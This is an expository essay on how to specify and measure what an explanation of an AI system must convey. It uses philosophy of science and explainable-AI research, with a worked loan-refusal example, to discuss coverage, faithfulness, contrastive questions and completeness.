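# Specifying and measuring what an explanation of an AI system must convey

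## What is explained, by what, and to whom

An explanation of an AI system is information meant to help a person understand what the system did or how it works. People want one when a system turns down their loan application, marks a scan as suspicious or gives an answer they doubt. Most modern systems are hard to explain because they are built on neural networks, which turn an input into an output through arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers acquired in training. Even a network's developers cannot tell from those numbers why it produced a given output. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for explaining such models.

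Producing an explanation of an AI system is easier than judging its quality, which requires a statement of what the explanation must convey and a way to measure whether it does. Researchers have not agreed on either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gathered 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

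### Target, explanans, explainer, recipient

The basic vocabulary comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) divided an explanation into an explanandum, the sentence describing the phenomenon to be explained, and an explanans, the sentences that account for it. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The sentence reporting this is the explanandum. The explanans consists of facts about the set-up (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, now in hot water) and laws of heat conduction and expansion. Together these imply that the glass warms and widens first, and that the mercury then expands by more than the glass did.

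Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call the explanandum the "explanation target," and "target" is the handier word. Hempel and Oppenheim insisted that the target is a sentence describing the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. This matters because any event has more features than an explanation could account for, and only a description specifies which ones to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim also allowed the target to be a regularity instead of an event, as when Newton's laws explain Galileo's law of falling bodies. In AI, the target can likewise be one decision or the rule behind many decisions.

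Explaining also involves people. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and adds an explainer, a recipient (the "explainee"), a context and a goal to the target, which is the system being explained. In its example, a phone app explains a smart coffee machine's faults to the owner, so the explainer and the target can be different systems. A repair technician asking about the same fault would need different information. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) likewise ties every explanation to an audience, a language and a purpose. Calling a system "explainable" is therefore incomplete without specifying what about it is explainable, and to whom. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) builds this requirement into its definition.

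What an explanation must convey also depends on what the recipient already believes. According to *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), a person who asks why a bank refused her a loan either knew too little to predict the refusal or expected the loan because of a mistaken belief. An explanation that supplies missing information may leave a mistaken belief uncorrected.

### One refusal, five targets

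Suppose that a bank's model looks at three facts in an applicant's file: late payments, many recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the person's credit record) and low income. It follows one rule:

*refuse if there are late payments, or if there are both many inquiries and a low income; otherwise approve.*

One applicant has all three. She was refused on two grounds, either of which would have been enough alone. Real credit models use many more facts, and nobody can write their rules on one line, but anyone can check an explanation against the small rule.

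Knowing who is asking for an explanation does not settle what they want explained. When the applicant asks the bank to explain the refusal, she may want to know which facts in her file led to this decision, and how. She may instead want to know the general rule, and then the answer has to include cases unlike her own, such as the fact that having many inquiries does not harm an applicant with a good income and no late payments. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes a loan applicant interested in machine learning who wants to know both why the system decided as it did and how it works inside.

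She may also wonder why the model has this rule rather than another. That question concerns the training data, the record of past loans from which the model learned. Earlier borrowers with late payments may have defaulted more often, or the bank's records may have been skewed. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists questions that users ask of AI products and puts those about training data in a separate category from "why" and "how".

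An explanation can also cover the bank's procedure, because the model may supply only one step of it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) cautions that a person guided by the model's results may make the final decision. An explanation of the model alone can then mislead. In a worked example in *AI Trust in business processes* (2020), a standard method attributed a predicted loan rejection to the application having gone to a skilled agent. But the bank sent applications to skilled agents because they combined large sums with low credit scores. Once the method took the process into account, the credit score appeared in the explanation. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes explanations of an organisation's process from explanations of a particular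 outcome. One type it recommends tells people whom to contact for a human review.

Finally, she may want to know how to get approved. Clearing the late payments would not be enough, because the many inquiries and the low income would still lead to a refusal. She would also need to either raise her income or reduce the inquiries. People can have different reasons for asking what would have changed the outcome. Freiesleben and König point out that age does not belong in advice on how to obtain a loan, because nobody can become younger, but that it does belong in an explanation meant to help someone contest a discriminatory decision.

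Freiesleben and König also warn against confusing a model's prediction with the real-world outcome it predicts. An account of why people on low incomes fail to repay loans is about borrowers, and it may be correct without explaining why this model refused this applicant.

### Four kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each fact in the input a number for its share in the output. To compute Shapley values, a common type of attribution taken from game theory, we start from a file with none of the three adverse facts, which the model would approve, then add the facts one at a time and note which addition turns approval into refusal. Late payments do so in four of the six possible orders, inquiries in one and low income in one, so the scores are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This ranking is sensible, but Merry and colleagues object that attributions show which features count without showing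 how the model uses them. The objection holds here, because nobody could tell from the three scores that inquiries and low income count against an applicant only in combination.

A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Buchholz quotes a well-known example in which an applicant earning £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have got them the loan. For the applicant with all three facts, one true counterfactual is "with no late payments and a higher income, you would have got the loan." The two kinds of explanation can look so alike in words that a refused applicant could easily mistake one for the other. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) puts a sentence about what was relevant to a refusal next to one about how much more income would have prevented it.

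*Written reasons* are a language model's own account of its answer, produced before or after the answer. If the bank used such a model, the model might write, "I declined this application because of repeated late payments." That text is also an output of the model, and researchers disagree about how well such texts match what produced the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports experiments in which models' explanations helped other models predict the explaining models' behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) takes the opposing side, partly because asking a model to explain itself may alter the decision.

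A *description of internal components* states what parts of the network do. It might identify a group of units that becomes active only when many inquiries and low income occur together, and that pushes the output towards refusal. A circuit is a set of parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Merry and colleagues require such a description to come with evidence, for instance that removing the part makes the behaviour disappear. Without such a test, a readable description can mislead. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of method, render internal states as ordinary text, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a text that describes a model as deciding to soften bad news, which sounds right but could be false of the model.

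### Coverage, faithfulness and understanding

People who call an explanation good may have any of three properties in mind. *Coverage* is the share of the required content that the explanation addresses. *Faithfulness* is agreement with what the model does to produce its output. An explanation is *understood* if the recipient grasps what it states.

Each can occur without the other two. Suppose the bank requires explanations of this decision to address payment history, inquiries and income, and the applicant does not know the bank's codes.

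- Coverage only: "PMT_HIST no effect; INQ_6M and INC_GRS each sufficient for D." It addresses all three items, gets all three wrong and means nothing to her.
- Faithfulness only: "DLQ_CNT ≥ 1 implies D." This is true of the model, since any late payment leads to a refusal, but it leaves out two required items and she cannot read it.
- Understanding only: "We turned you down because you have moved house too often." She follows every word, but the model never looks at addresses and the sentence addresses nothing on the list.

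On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the last sentence would not explain anything, because they required the explanans to be true. Leue and colleagues also want correctness in the definition. Buchholz uses "explanation" for whatever XAI techniques output, true or not. This looser usage is more practical for measurement, because a tester needs something to score before knowing whether it is true.

An explanation can be faithful but cover too little to be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but gives no risk factors, nothing related to a diagnosis and no help with what to do next.

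Faithfulness concerns how accurately an explanation describes the model. As Merry and colleagues note, a complete and valid explanation can describe a model that is wrong about reality. If the bank's rule is unfair, a faithful explanation will describe that unfair rule. Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. A bank that wants to look reasonable has a motive to give a justification instead of an explanation.

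Understanding is easy to confuse with being convinced. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and suggests that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of the explanations' quality or correctness, so it proves little that users are more satisfied with an explanation than without one. A test of understanding has to measure what the reader believes after reading the explanation, but an applicant who scored perfectly on a test of the house-moving sentence would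 only have acquired a false belief.

### Why the target comes first

Take the sentence "The model refused you because of your late payments." How much of the required content it supplies depends on the target.

| Target | A full answer | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| This decision | How each of the three facts bore on the refusal | One fact of three |
| The general rule | Both routes to a refusal | One route of two |
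| The training data | The past loans behind the rule | Nothing |
| The bank's procedure | Who or what decided at each step, and how to get a review | At most one step |
| The way to approval | Clear the late payments, and either raise income or reduce inquiries | One change of two, which would not bring approval by itself |

The same sentence can score a third, a half or zero. Its faithfulness also depends on what "because" means. The sentence is true if "because" means that late payments were enough for a refusal, but false if it means that she would have got the loan without them.

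*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) examines language models' accounts of why people choose as they do. It argues that until the target of an explanation is named, there is no definite claim to test and no way to choose the evidence. Testing a claim about what a person attended to requires data such as eye movements, while testing a claim about fear of losses requires choices in which the gains and losses have changed. The target must be named in advance because an account that mentions every familiar motive could otherwise be credited with whichever one fits the data. A bank that listed every fact in the file could claim to have explained its decision in the same way.

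Much XAI research does not specify what its explanations should convey. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of an explainability objective, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the model's errors. An objective can be clear without being formal, and Moshkovitz and colleagues ask only that a problem statement specify what the explanation is about and whom it is for. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) similarly calls for papers to state which specific questions a method answers.

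Moshkovitz and colleagues answer the objection that machine learning has usually developed working methods before theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its rising predictive performance, and that XAI has none. This seems right, because an image classifier's errors can be counted once someone has labelled the images, whereas an explanation has no errors to count until someone has said what it explains.

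Naming "this decision" only partly specifies what to explain. The applicant may want to know why the model refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her when it approved her neighbour, and the facts that answer one of these questions may not answer the other.

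## Dividing the target into aspects and questions

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), used the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 to show how many features a single event has. A complete description would have to give the lava's path, its temperature at every point, and the fate of every person and animal involved. It would also have to include the display of some victims' remains in a Naples museum and everything people have since written about the eruption. Hempel saw no satisfactory way to separate facts that are aspects of the event from facts that are not. A complete explanation of the eruption is therefore impossible, because nobody can describe it completely.

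People still explain events, because they ask about some aspects and ignore the rest. A noun phrase such as "the eruption of Vesuvius" names what Hempel called a concrete event. Each aspect of the event takes a whole sentence to state, for instance that the eruption killed more than 1,000 people in Pompeii. The question "why is it the case that *p*?" makes sense only when a sentence replaces *p*, and the context of the inquiry determines which sentences the inquirer has in mind. Hempel rejected the philosopher Michael Scriven's proposal that an acceptable explanation must accommodate every known fact about the circumstances. He replied that nobody who asks how a bridge was destroyed in wartime expects an account of the shape and position of every fragment.

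The choice of sentence also affects how much an explanation must contain. Hempel imagined a copper rod that lengthens while someone heats and stretches it at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching is enough to explain *that* it lengthened, but we need both to explain why it lengthened by a particular amount. Hempel called an event overdetermined when it has two or more such alternative explanations, as the applicant's refusal does. Either ground for refusal explains why the model refused her, but neither alone explains why she would have failed on two counts.

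### Questions and their contrasts

A sentence may still leave open what someone wants to know about it. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and identified such a question by three components:

- the *topic* P, the proposition for which the questioner wants a reason;
- the *contrast class* X, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
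- the *relevance relation* R, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

The question is then the triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, and a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives this answer asserts that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" signals that A is relevant in the sense R.

In van Fraassen's example, if we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, we can answer that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, we need his motives. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. We can answer "Why does the blood circulate?" with the heart's pumping if the questioner wants a mechanism, or with the body's need for oxygen if the questioner wants a function. Similarly, someone who asks "why did the model refuse me?" may want facts in the file or the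 bank's purpose in having such a rule.

A why-question also has presuppositions. Van Fraassen observed that it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis (a form of paralysis caused by syphilis) if both have it. Likewise, if the applicant asks "why me and not my neighbour?" when the bank refused them both, the right response is to correct the false assumption.

The philosopher Peter Lipton developed this idea in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990). He called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and held that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the foil's case. For example, most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so "Jones had syphilis" gives us little reason to expect paresis. But it does explain why Jones developed paresis and Smith did not, if Smith never had syphilis. A contrastive question can therefore be easier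 to answer than a plain one. Plain questions may not be a separate kind, since *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that "why did Adam eat the apple?" can also be put in contrastive form.

In the loan case, the applicant might have two neighbours who were both approved and have no late payments. The first has a low income but few inquiries, and the second has a good income but many inquiries.

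| Question | Facts that answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse her instead of approving her? | Late payments; or many inquiries together with low income |
| Why did it refuse her and not the first neighbour? | Late payments; or many inquiries |
| Why did it refuse her and not the second neighbour? | Late payments; or low income |

"Your income is low" fully answers the last question. It does not answer the second question, because the first neighbour's income is also low. For the first question, it gives only half of one ground.

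*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against part of this picture, the view that an explanation's truth depends on a contrast and a relevance relation supplied by context. The loan example does not rely on that view, because each question in the table states its contrast explicitly.

Van Fraassen was less confident about grading answers than about analysing questions. He would ask how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. One answer may make another irrelevant. At a certain university, women had a lower admission rate than men, but only because they tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex no longer helps explain why the university turned her down, so the department is the better answer. This test doesn't settle the loan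 case, because each of the two grounds guarantees a refusal and so makes the other irrelevant. Van Fraassen had no formula for combining the criteria and doubted the value of reducing them to a single number.

### Answers meant to produce understanding

Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory covers the act of explaining as well as its content. On his account, a person explains something by saying words with the intention that the listener come to understand it by knowing that those words express a correct answer to the question. Philosophers call such an act illocutionary, and promising is another example. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) illustrates the difference between answering and explaining with the question "How are you doing?" Someone who says "I am fine" has only answered, but is closer to explaining if they add that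 they had been worried about having COVID-19 and turned out not to have it.

Achinstein did not restrict explanations to causes or to why-questions. He allowed a speaker to leave out what a particular listener already knows, and he recognised rules, which he called instructions, for what a correct answer must be like in a given setting. He deliberately did not classify questions. Sovrano and Vitali report that he also declined to define a measure of how pertinent an answer is, because what makes something understandable depends on the interests and background of the person trying to understand it. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, he argued that his own theory is genuinely pragmatic and that van Fraassen's is not, although van Fraassen claimed it was.

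Hempel agreed that the everyday notion of explaining involves a listener. His example was a man puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man only needed to hear that the set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. But for science, Hempel wanted a notion of explanation that, like the mathematical notion of proof, mentions no persons. The two positions can be combined, because even if a person's interests determine which sentence needs explaining, whether a set of facts explains that sentence can still be independent of what anyone thinks.

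### Target and aspect in software definitions

Software engineers have to write requirements that other people can check, and "The system shall be explainable" is a poor one. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) recall that even "usability" may mean long-term efficiency to some developers and simplicity to others.

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) tre

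ats explainability as a quality a system should have, like security. It defines an explanation of X as information that, when processed in a context C, makes any representative of a target group G understand X with respect to an aspect Y. A representative is someone with the knowledge and abilities typical of the group. For the applicant's letter, X is the refusal, Y might be her income, G is applicants without financial training, and C is reading the letter at home.

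An earlier paper from the same year, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, had no separate term for Y and called the aspect itself the explanandum. Its example is a car navigation system that takes the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction. The driver asks why the fastest route does not stay on the freeway. The system's message log contains the reason, an accident ahead, but only an engineer could read the log. A symbol on the map might be enough for the driver. The paper warned that questions in ordinary language are often imprecise, and that comparing explanations requires a common way of describing what they explain.

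Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, arrived at their definition by reviewing 229 papers and discussing the results with six philosophers and psychologists. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if some explainer can give A information that enables A to understand X. They found nine answers in the literature to the question of what X should be:

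- the system in general;
- its reasoning processes;
- its inner logic, such as how outputs depend on inputs;
- its model's internals, such as parameters;
- its intention;
- its behaviour;
- its decision, including the underlying criteria;
- its performance, such as accuracy;
- its knowledge about the user or the world.

This list records what researchers have wanted to explain, and its items overlap. For example, the bank's one-line rule would describe the reasoning, the inner logic and the criteria for the decision.

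Leue and colleagues compared the definitions in 2026 and found that only Köhl and colleagues separate the aspect from the explanandum. Leue and colleagues merged the two, so an explanandum is either a system in general or a specific aspect of it.

An advantage of merging is that nobody has to decide whether "the part that income played in the refusal" is a target or an aspect of one. In practice it can be both, because the applicant may first ask about the refusal, learn that income had something to do with it, and then ask why income matters.

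With the merged definition, a developer loses a way to state that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a letter deals only with late payments. Under the definition with a separate Y, it explains the refusal with respect to payment history but not inquiries or income, so it covers one aspect out of three. Under the merged definition, it explains one explanandum, the part that late payments played, and may do so perfectly. Nothing in the definition connects that explanandum with the other two. Leue and colleagues list completeness among the properties of an explanation's content, but completeness requires a whole of which the content is a part. A developer could restore the connection by recording which explananda belong to which larger one, but this would bring back the separate Y under another name. It is therefore better to keep target and aspect separate when measuring coverage.

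### Standard lists of questions

None of these definitions gives the list of aspects. One way to get a list is to start from questions people ask about almost anything.

Sovrano and Vitali came to this idea through a difficulty in Achinstein's theory. A professor can explain a subject to students who know too little about it to have asked anything, so it is not obvious which question the lecture answers. Sovrano and Vitali proposed that the professor anticipates questions, such as what the thing is, what it is for and how it works. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) defines an archetypal question as an archetype, such as why, how, what for, what if, who or when, applied to a specific aspect of the explanandum. If the explanandum is heart disease, the aspects include "angina" and "stroke", and "What is angina?" is an archetypal question.

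Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge two departures from Achinstein. They supply the sort of classification that he avoided, and they replace the explainer's intention, which is hard to program, with answering unasked questions. Their Degree of Explainability score is based on the assumption that a text explains better the more of these questions it answers.

They have some evidence for it from two studies. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) took an IBM credit approval system that gave a fixed explanation of each decision, and added interactive overviews organised by archetypal questions. In a study with more than 100 participants, the overviews improved effectiveness, a standard measure of how well people achieve their goals with a system (p = 0.036). *Generating User-Centred Explanations* compared three versions of an explanatory tool in a study with more than 60 participants.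 The first version presented all the information at once, the second answered only "how" and "why", and the third answered many more archetypal questions and also let people ask their own. Effectiveness again improved. But the third version differed from the second in two ways, so a gain between them could have come from letting people ask their own questions and not from the extra archetypes. The first study has a similar weakness, because the overviews were interactive and the fixed explanation was not.

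Liao and colleagues went about it differently in *Questioning the AI*. They began with the kinds of explanation that XAI methods can produce and worked out which user questions each kind answers, drawing on earlier research into what people ask of automated systems. They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners who worked on AI products, and added questions that their draft had missed. The resulting question bank has nine main categories, plus a remainder for matters such as how the system changes over time. Here it is applied to the loan:

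| Category | A question the applicant might ask | Answer from the bank's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the model learn from? | None |
| Output | Is "refuse" final, or advice to an employee? | None |
| Performance | How often does it refuse people who would have repaid? | None |
| How | What rule does it follow? | The rule itself |
| Why | Which facts led to my refusal? | All three, on two grounds |
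| Why not | Why did it not approve me? | Either ground ruled approval out |
| What if | What if I had no late payments? | Still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Clear the late payments, and either raise income or reduce inquiries |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Income or inquiries or both, if the late payments remain |

A complete and correct statement of the model's rule does not answer the questions in a third of the categories. The interviews strengthen the question bank, because a list based only on existing methods would tend to contain only questions that those methods can answer. Its weakness is that practitioners were speaking for their users, and an applicant refused by a lender may not be a user of the lender's product.

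### The lists compared

Each approach gives a different list for the same refusal.

| Source | Items on the list |
|---|---|
| Hempel | That the model refused her; that it had two grounds; any other true sentence about the event |
| Van Fraassen | Refused instead of approved; her and not the first neighbour; her and not the second |
| Köhl and colleagues | The refusal with respect to payment history, inquiries and income |
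| Chazette and colleagues | The decision, the inner logic, the performance and six others |
| Sovrano and Vitali | What, why, how and other archetypes, for each of "payment", "inquiry", "income" and so on |
| Liao and colleagues | The nine categories above |

Only the lists by Chazette and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues have an item specifically for the model's error rate. Chazette and colleagues' list covers only the system, so it has no item for a bank employee who can overrule the model. Only the list based on van Fraassen's approach includes the contrasts with the neighbours as separate items.

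The same explanation of the same decision can score differently depending on how the target is divided. The earlier example, "The model refused you because of your late payments," answers all three of the contrastive questions, since neither neighbour has late payments and late payments are enough for a refusal. It addresses only one of the three aspects in the file, and at most two of the nine categories in the question bank, "why" and "why not".

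### Nouns, hidden contrasts and grain

Sovrano and Vitali's aspects are nouns, whereas Hempel insisted on sentences. Nouns are convenient because a program can extract them from a text, but a noun can leave the question unclear even when paired with an archetype such as "why". "Why income?" could mean why the model considers income, why the applicant's income is low, or why her income counted against her. The statement "We look at income because it predicts repayment" answers the first question and doesn't help with the third, yet a scorer who only checks whether the explanation deals with income would accept it.

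Sentences also have a drawback, because a why-question about a sentence presupposes that the sentence is true. "Why did moving house count against me?" has no direct answer if the model does not use addresses, as is the case here. The noun "address" could stay on the list with "no effect" as the correct entry, which is what an applicant who suspects that her neighbourhood counted against her needs to know. Items are therefore better written as questions that leave the answer open, such as "whether, and how, her address affected the decision".

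An item in a list of questions can also leave the contrast unspecified. The "why not" category of the question bank includes questions about why a case received one prediction instead of another and why two cases received different predictions. A lender could tell the applicant that her income is low, which explains why she did worse than the second neighbour, and record "why not" as answered, even though she may have been asking about the first neighbour. The item needs to name the foil, which is the alternative prediction or the other case in the comparison.

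Grain, meaning how finely the list divides the target, causes more trouble because changing it can raise or lower coverage even when the explanation stays the same. The sentence about late payments addresses one aspect of three when the list is payment history, inquiries and income. If someone splits payment history into card payments, rent and phone bills, and credits the sentence with all of them, its coverage rises to three out of five. If they instead split inquiries into two types of lender, and income into wages and other income, its coverage drops to one out of five.

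Aspects taken from text can also overlap. In the sentence "the customer opened a new bank account", Sovrano and Vitali identify "customer", "bank" and "bank account" as different entities, and a detail about the account might count towards two of them. Their software arranges such entities in a hierarchy, which suggests a scoring method that gives each broad aspect a fixed weight and divides that weight among its parts. Splitting an aspect would then not change its importance. This works only if someone has already chosen the broad aspects and their weights.

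### Who decides what belongs on the list

This supports a general objection to coverage scores. If there is no single right way to divide a target, a score depends on who wrote the list of aspects or questions, and a bank could write one to suit the letters it already sends. The philosophers discussed above do little to prevent this. Hempel set no limit to the aspects of an event, and Achinstein refused to classify questions. Van Fraassen allowed even witches' spells to count as relevant to why an electrical conductor warped, and left them to be rejected later, when answers are evaluated. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, without some restriction on the relevance relation, almost anything could explain anything.

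The usual reply is that the recipient's purpose determines the list. Hempel's remark about the context of the inquiry points that way, as does the goal in Leue and colleagues' definition. Langer, Oster and colleagues, in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), trace the need for explanations to people who have interests, goals and expectations regarding a system. If the applicant wants a loan, an item belongs on her list when knowing the answer could change what she does next. This test excludes the time at which the model ran, but includes her late payments and the fact that inquiries and low income count against her only in combination. Her purpose also helps determine how finely to divide the items. If she can pay off her card and her rent separately, she needs to know whether paying off only one would help, and under the bank's rule it would not. If she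 wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, her age belongs on the list too, even if the entry is "no effect".

Scores still depend on a list, but the reply shows that the choice of list need not be arbitrary. Once someone has stated a purpose, whether an item serves it is a question of fact. If a bank left inquiries and income off the list for an applicant seeking approval, it would be demonstrably wrong, because she could clear her late payments, apply again and still be refused.

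Someone still has to state the purpose, and a bank that is allowed to do so can choose whichever purpose its letters serve best. Asking the applicant is fairer but not always enough. Like the students in the lecture, she may not know what there is to ask, and she may learn only from the explanation that she has grounds for a complaint. Standard question lists can serve as prompts here, even if they are a poor scoring scheme. Members of a target group may also want different things. A representative applicant can stand in for the others' reading ability more easily than for their reasons for reading, so a bank that writes to all of them needs several question lists or a longer one. Scores based on different purposes are also not comparable. A letter that covers 80% of what an applicant needs for a complaint is not necessarily better than one that covers 60% of what she needs to get a loan.

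## How much an explanation must include

A list of aspects or questions doesn't specify how complete each answer must be. "Because of your late payments" is a true answer to the applicant's question, but she would be refused again if she acted on it. Scoring an explanation for coverage therefore requires a standard for when an answer is complete.

### The whole causal history

By the strictest standard, an explanation is complete only when nothing relevant can be added. Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, called such an explanation an ideal explanatory text. It would set out all the causes of an event, the causes of those causes, the mechanisms connecting them and the laws those mechanisms follow. Railton did not expect scientists to write such texts. He held that a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the ideal text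 contains, so a real explanation conveys part of that text.

The philosopher David Lewis, who acknowledged a large debt to Railton, took a similar view. In *Causal Explanation*, he argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together. Each of these has its own causes, reaching back to the driver's childhood and the building of the road. Lewis called the strongest true statement about this history "the whole explanation" and thought it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey it.

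Naming a cause is only one way to give such information. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. The "no effect" entry for the applicant's address is informative in the same way.

Lewis concluded that answers to why-questions are always partial, with only a fuzzy line between enough and not enough. The whole history is therefore useless as a scoring standard, since every letter a bank could send would cover almost none of it. More useful is his list of ways in which an act of explaining can fall short:

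- the information is false;
- it is true but rules out little, or leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another;
- it is true, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it;
- the recipient knew it already;
- it concerns a part of the history that the recipient did not ask about;
- the recipient cannot take it in, because there is too much of it, or it is a jumble, or it is unconvincing;
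- it leaves a mistaken belief of the recipient's uncorrected.

"Because of your late payments" is a true explanation of why an applicant was denied a loan, but it reveals little about how the model treated the rest of her file. It also doesn't correct her if she mistakenly believes that clearing the late payments will get her the loan.

Part of the ideal text is available for AI systems. Nobody can write down every cause of a car crash, but a bank could print every number in its network and every step of arithmetic between the applicant's file and the refusal. The printout would be a complete record of the computation, but it would omit how the network acquired those numbers, and it would be unreadable. The difficulty in explaining a network's decision is therefore more in selecting information than in obtaining it.

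### What makes a difference to the contrast

One way to limit an explanation of an event is to include only the causal influences that made a difference to whether it occurred. Michael Strevens's *Depth* takes this approach and proposes a test of relevance meant to pick out those influences.

The "new mechanists", philosophers who explain a phenomenon by describing a system's parts, what the parts do and how they are organised, have disagreed about how much an explanation should leave out. Critics accused them of holding that more detail always improves an explanation. Carl Craver, one of the mechanists, denies this. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that people have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

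Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller reply in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and a chosen alternative. An explanation is complete when it includes everything that makes a difference to that contrast, which can be very little detail or a great deal. In *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues compare asking why there was an accident rather than none with asking why it happened at 16:02:34.726 rather than 16:02:35.123. The driver's drunkenness might answer the first question, but answering the second would require speeds and distances that nobody would otherwise mention.

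*How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, by Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, describes a procedure for finding the difference-makers. Kohár and Krickel developed this procedure in 2021 from Craver and Kaplan's idea. Suppose we want to know why a neuron's electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher.

1. Identify the mechanism that produces the actual signal.
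2. Identify all the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Find the one among them that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the actual mechanism and this closest alternative, keeping only those that all the mechanisms with higher peaks share.

The last condition rules out accidental differences. A feature found only in neurons that peak at 35 millivolts does not explain why this neuron stays at 30 rather than going higher.

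We can try the procedure on the refusal, with approval as the contrast. The applicant has late payments, many inquiries and a low income. The model would approve only files that have no late payments and also have few inquiries, a good income, or both. The closest of these differ from her file in two facts. But late payments are the only single fact that separates her file from every approved file, because some approved files have many inquiries and some have a low income. If we compare facts one at a time, the procedure therefore returns "late payments", the answer that leads to a second refusal.

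The result improves if a difference can also be a combination of facts. Her file combines many inquiries with a low income, and none of the approved files does. Krickel and colleagues allow for this, since they want a description general enough to capture what all the alternatives have in common. The complete answer is then that she has late payments and combines many inquiries with a low income, while approval requires having neither problem. To get this answer, we had to choose both a contrast and what sort of difference to look for.

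Craver and Kaplan regard explanations as things in the world, independent of anyone's interests. Kohár and Krickel object that the contrasts used in this account are ways of representing what happened. This objection matters little for scoring, as long as someone states the contrast in advance.

The contrast between refusal and approval does not determine whether an explanation should describe the facts in the file, groups of units in the network or individual numbers in it. Kohár and Krickel propose choosing the level at which an intervention would produce the outcome with the least effort, and Krickel and colleagues concede that this may depend on practical matters such as the available tools. The applicant can change her income but not the network's numbers, while an engineer repairing the model can change the numbers but not the applicant's income, so the same contrast can require a different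 explanation for each. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly criticizes the philosopher James Woodward for holding that, once the contrast is fixed, the setting in which people communicate has no bearing on an explanation's quality.

In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu objects that accounts of mechanistic explanation do not specify how to show that an explanation is complete, and proposes simulating the described mechanism to see whether it is enough to produce the phenomenon. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network itself. Circuit completeness, for example, requires a proposed circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same parts are removed from both.

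### Degrees of explanation

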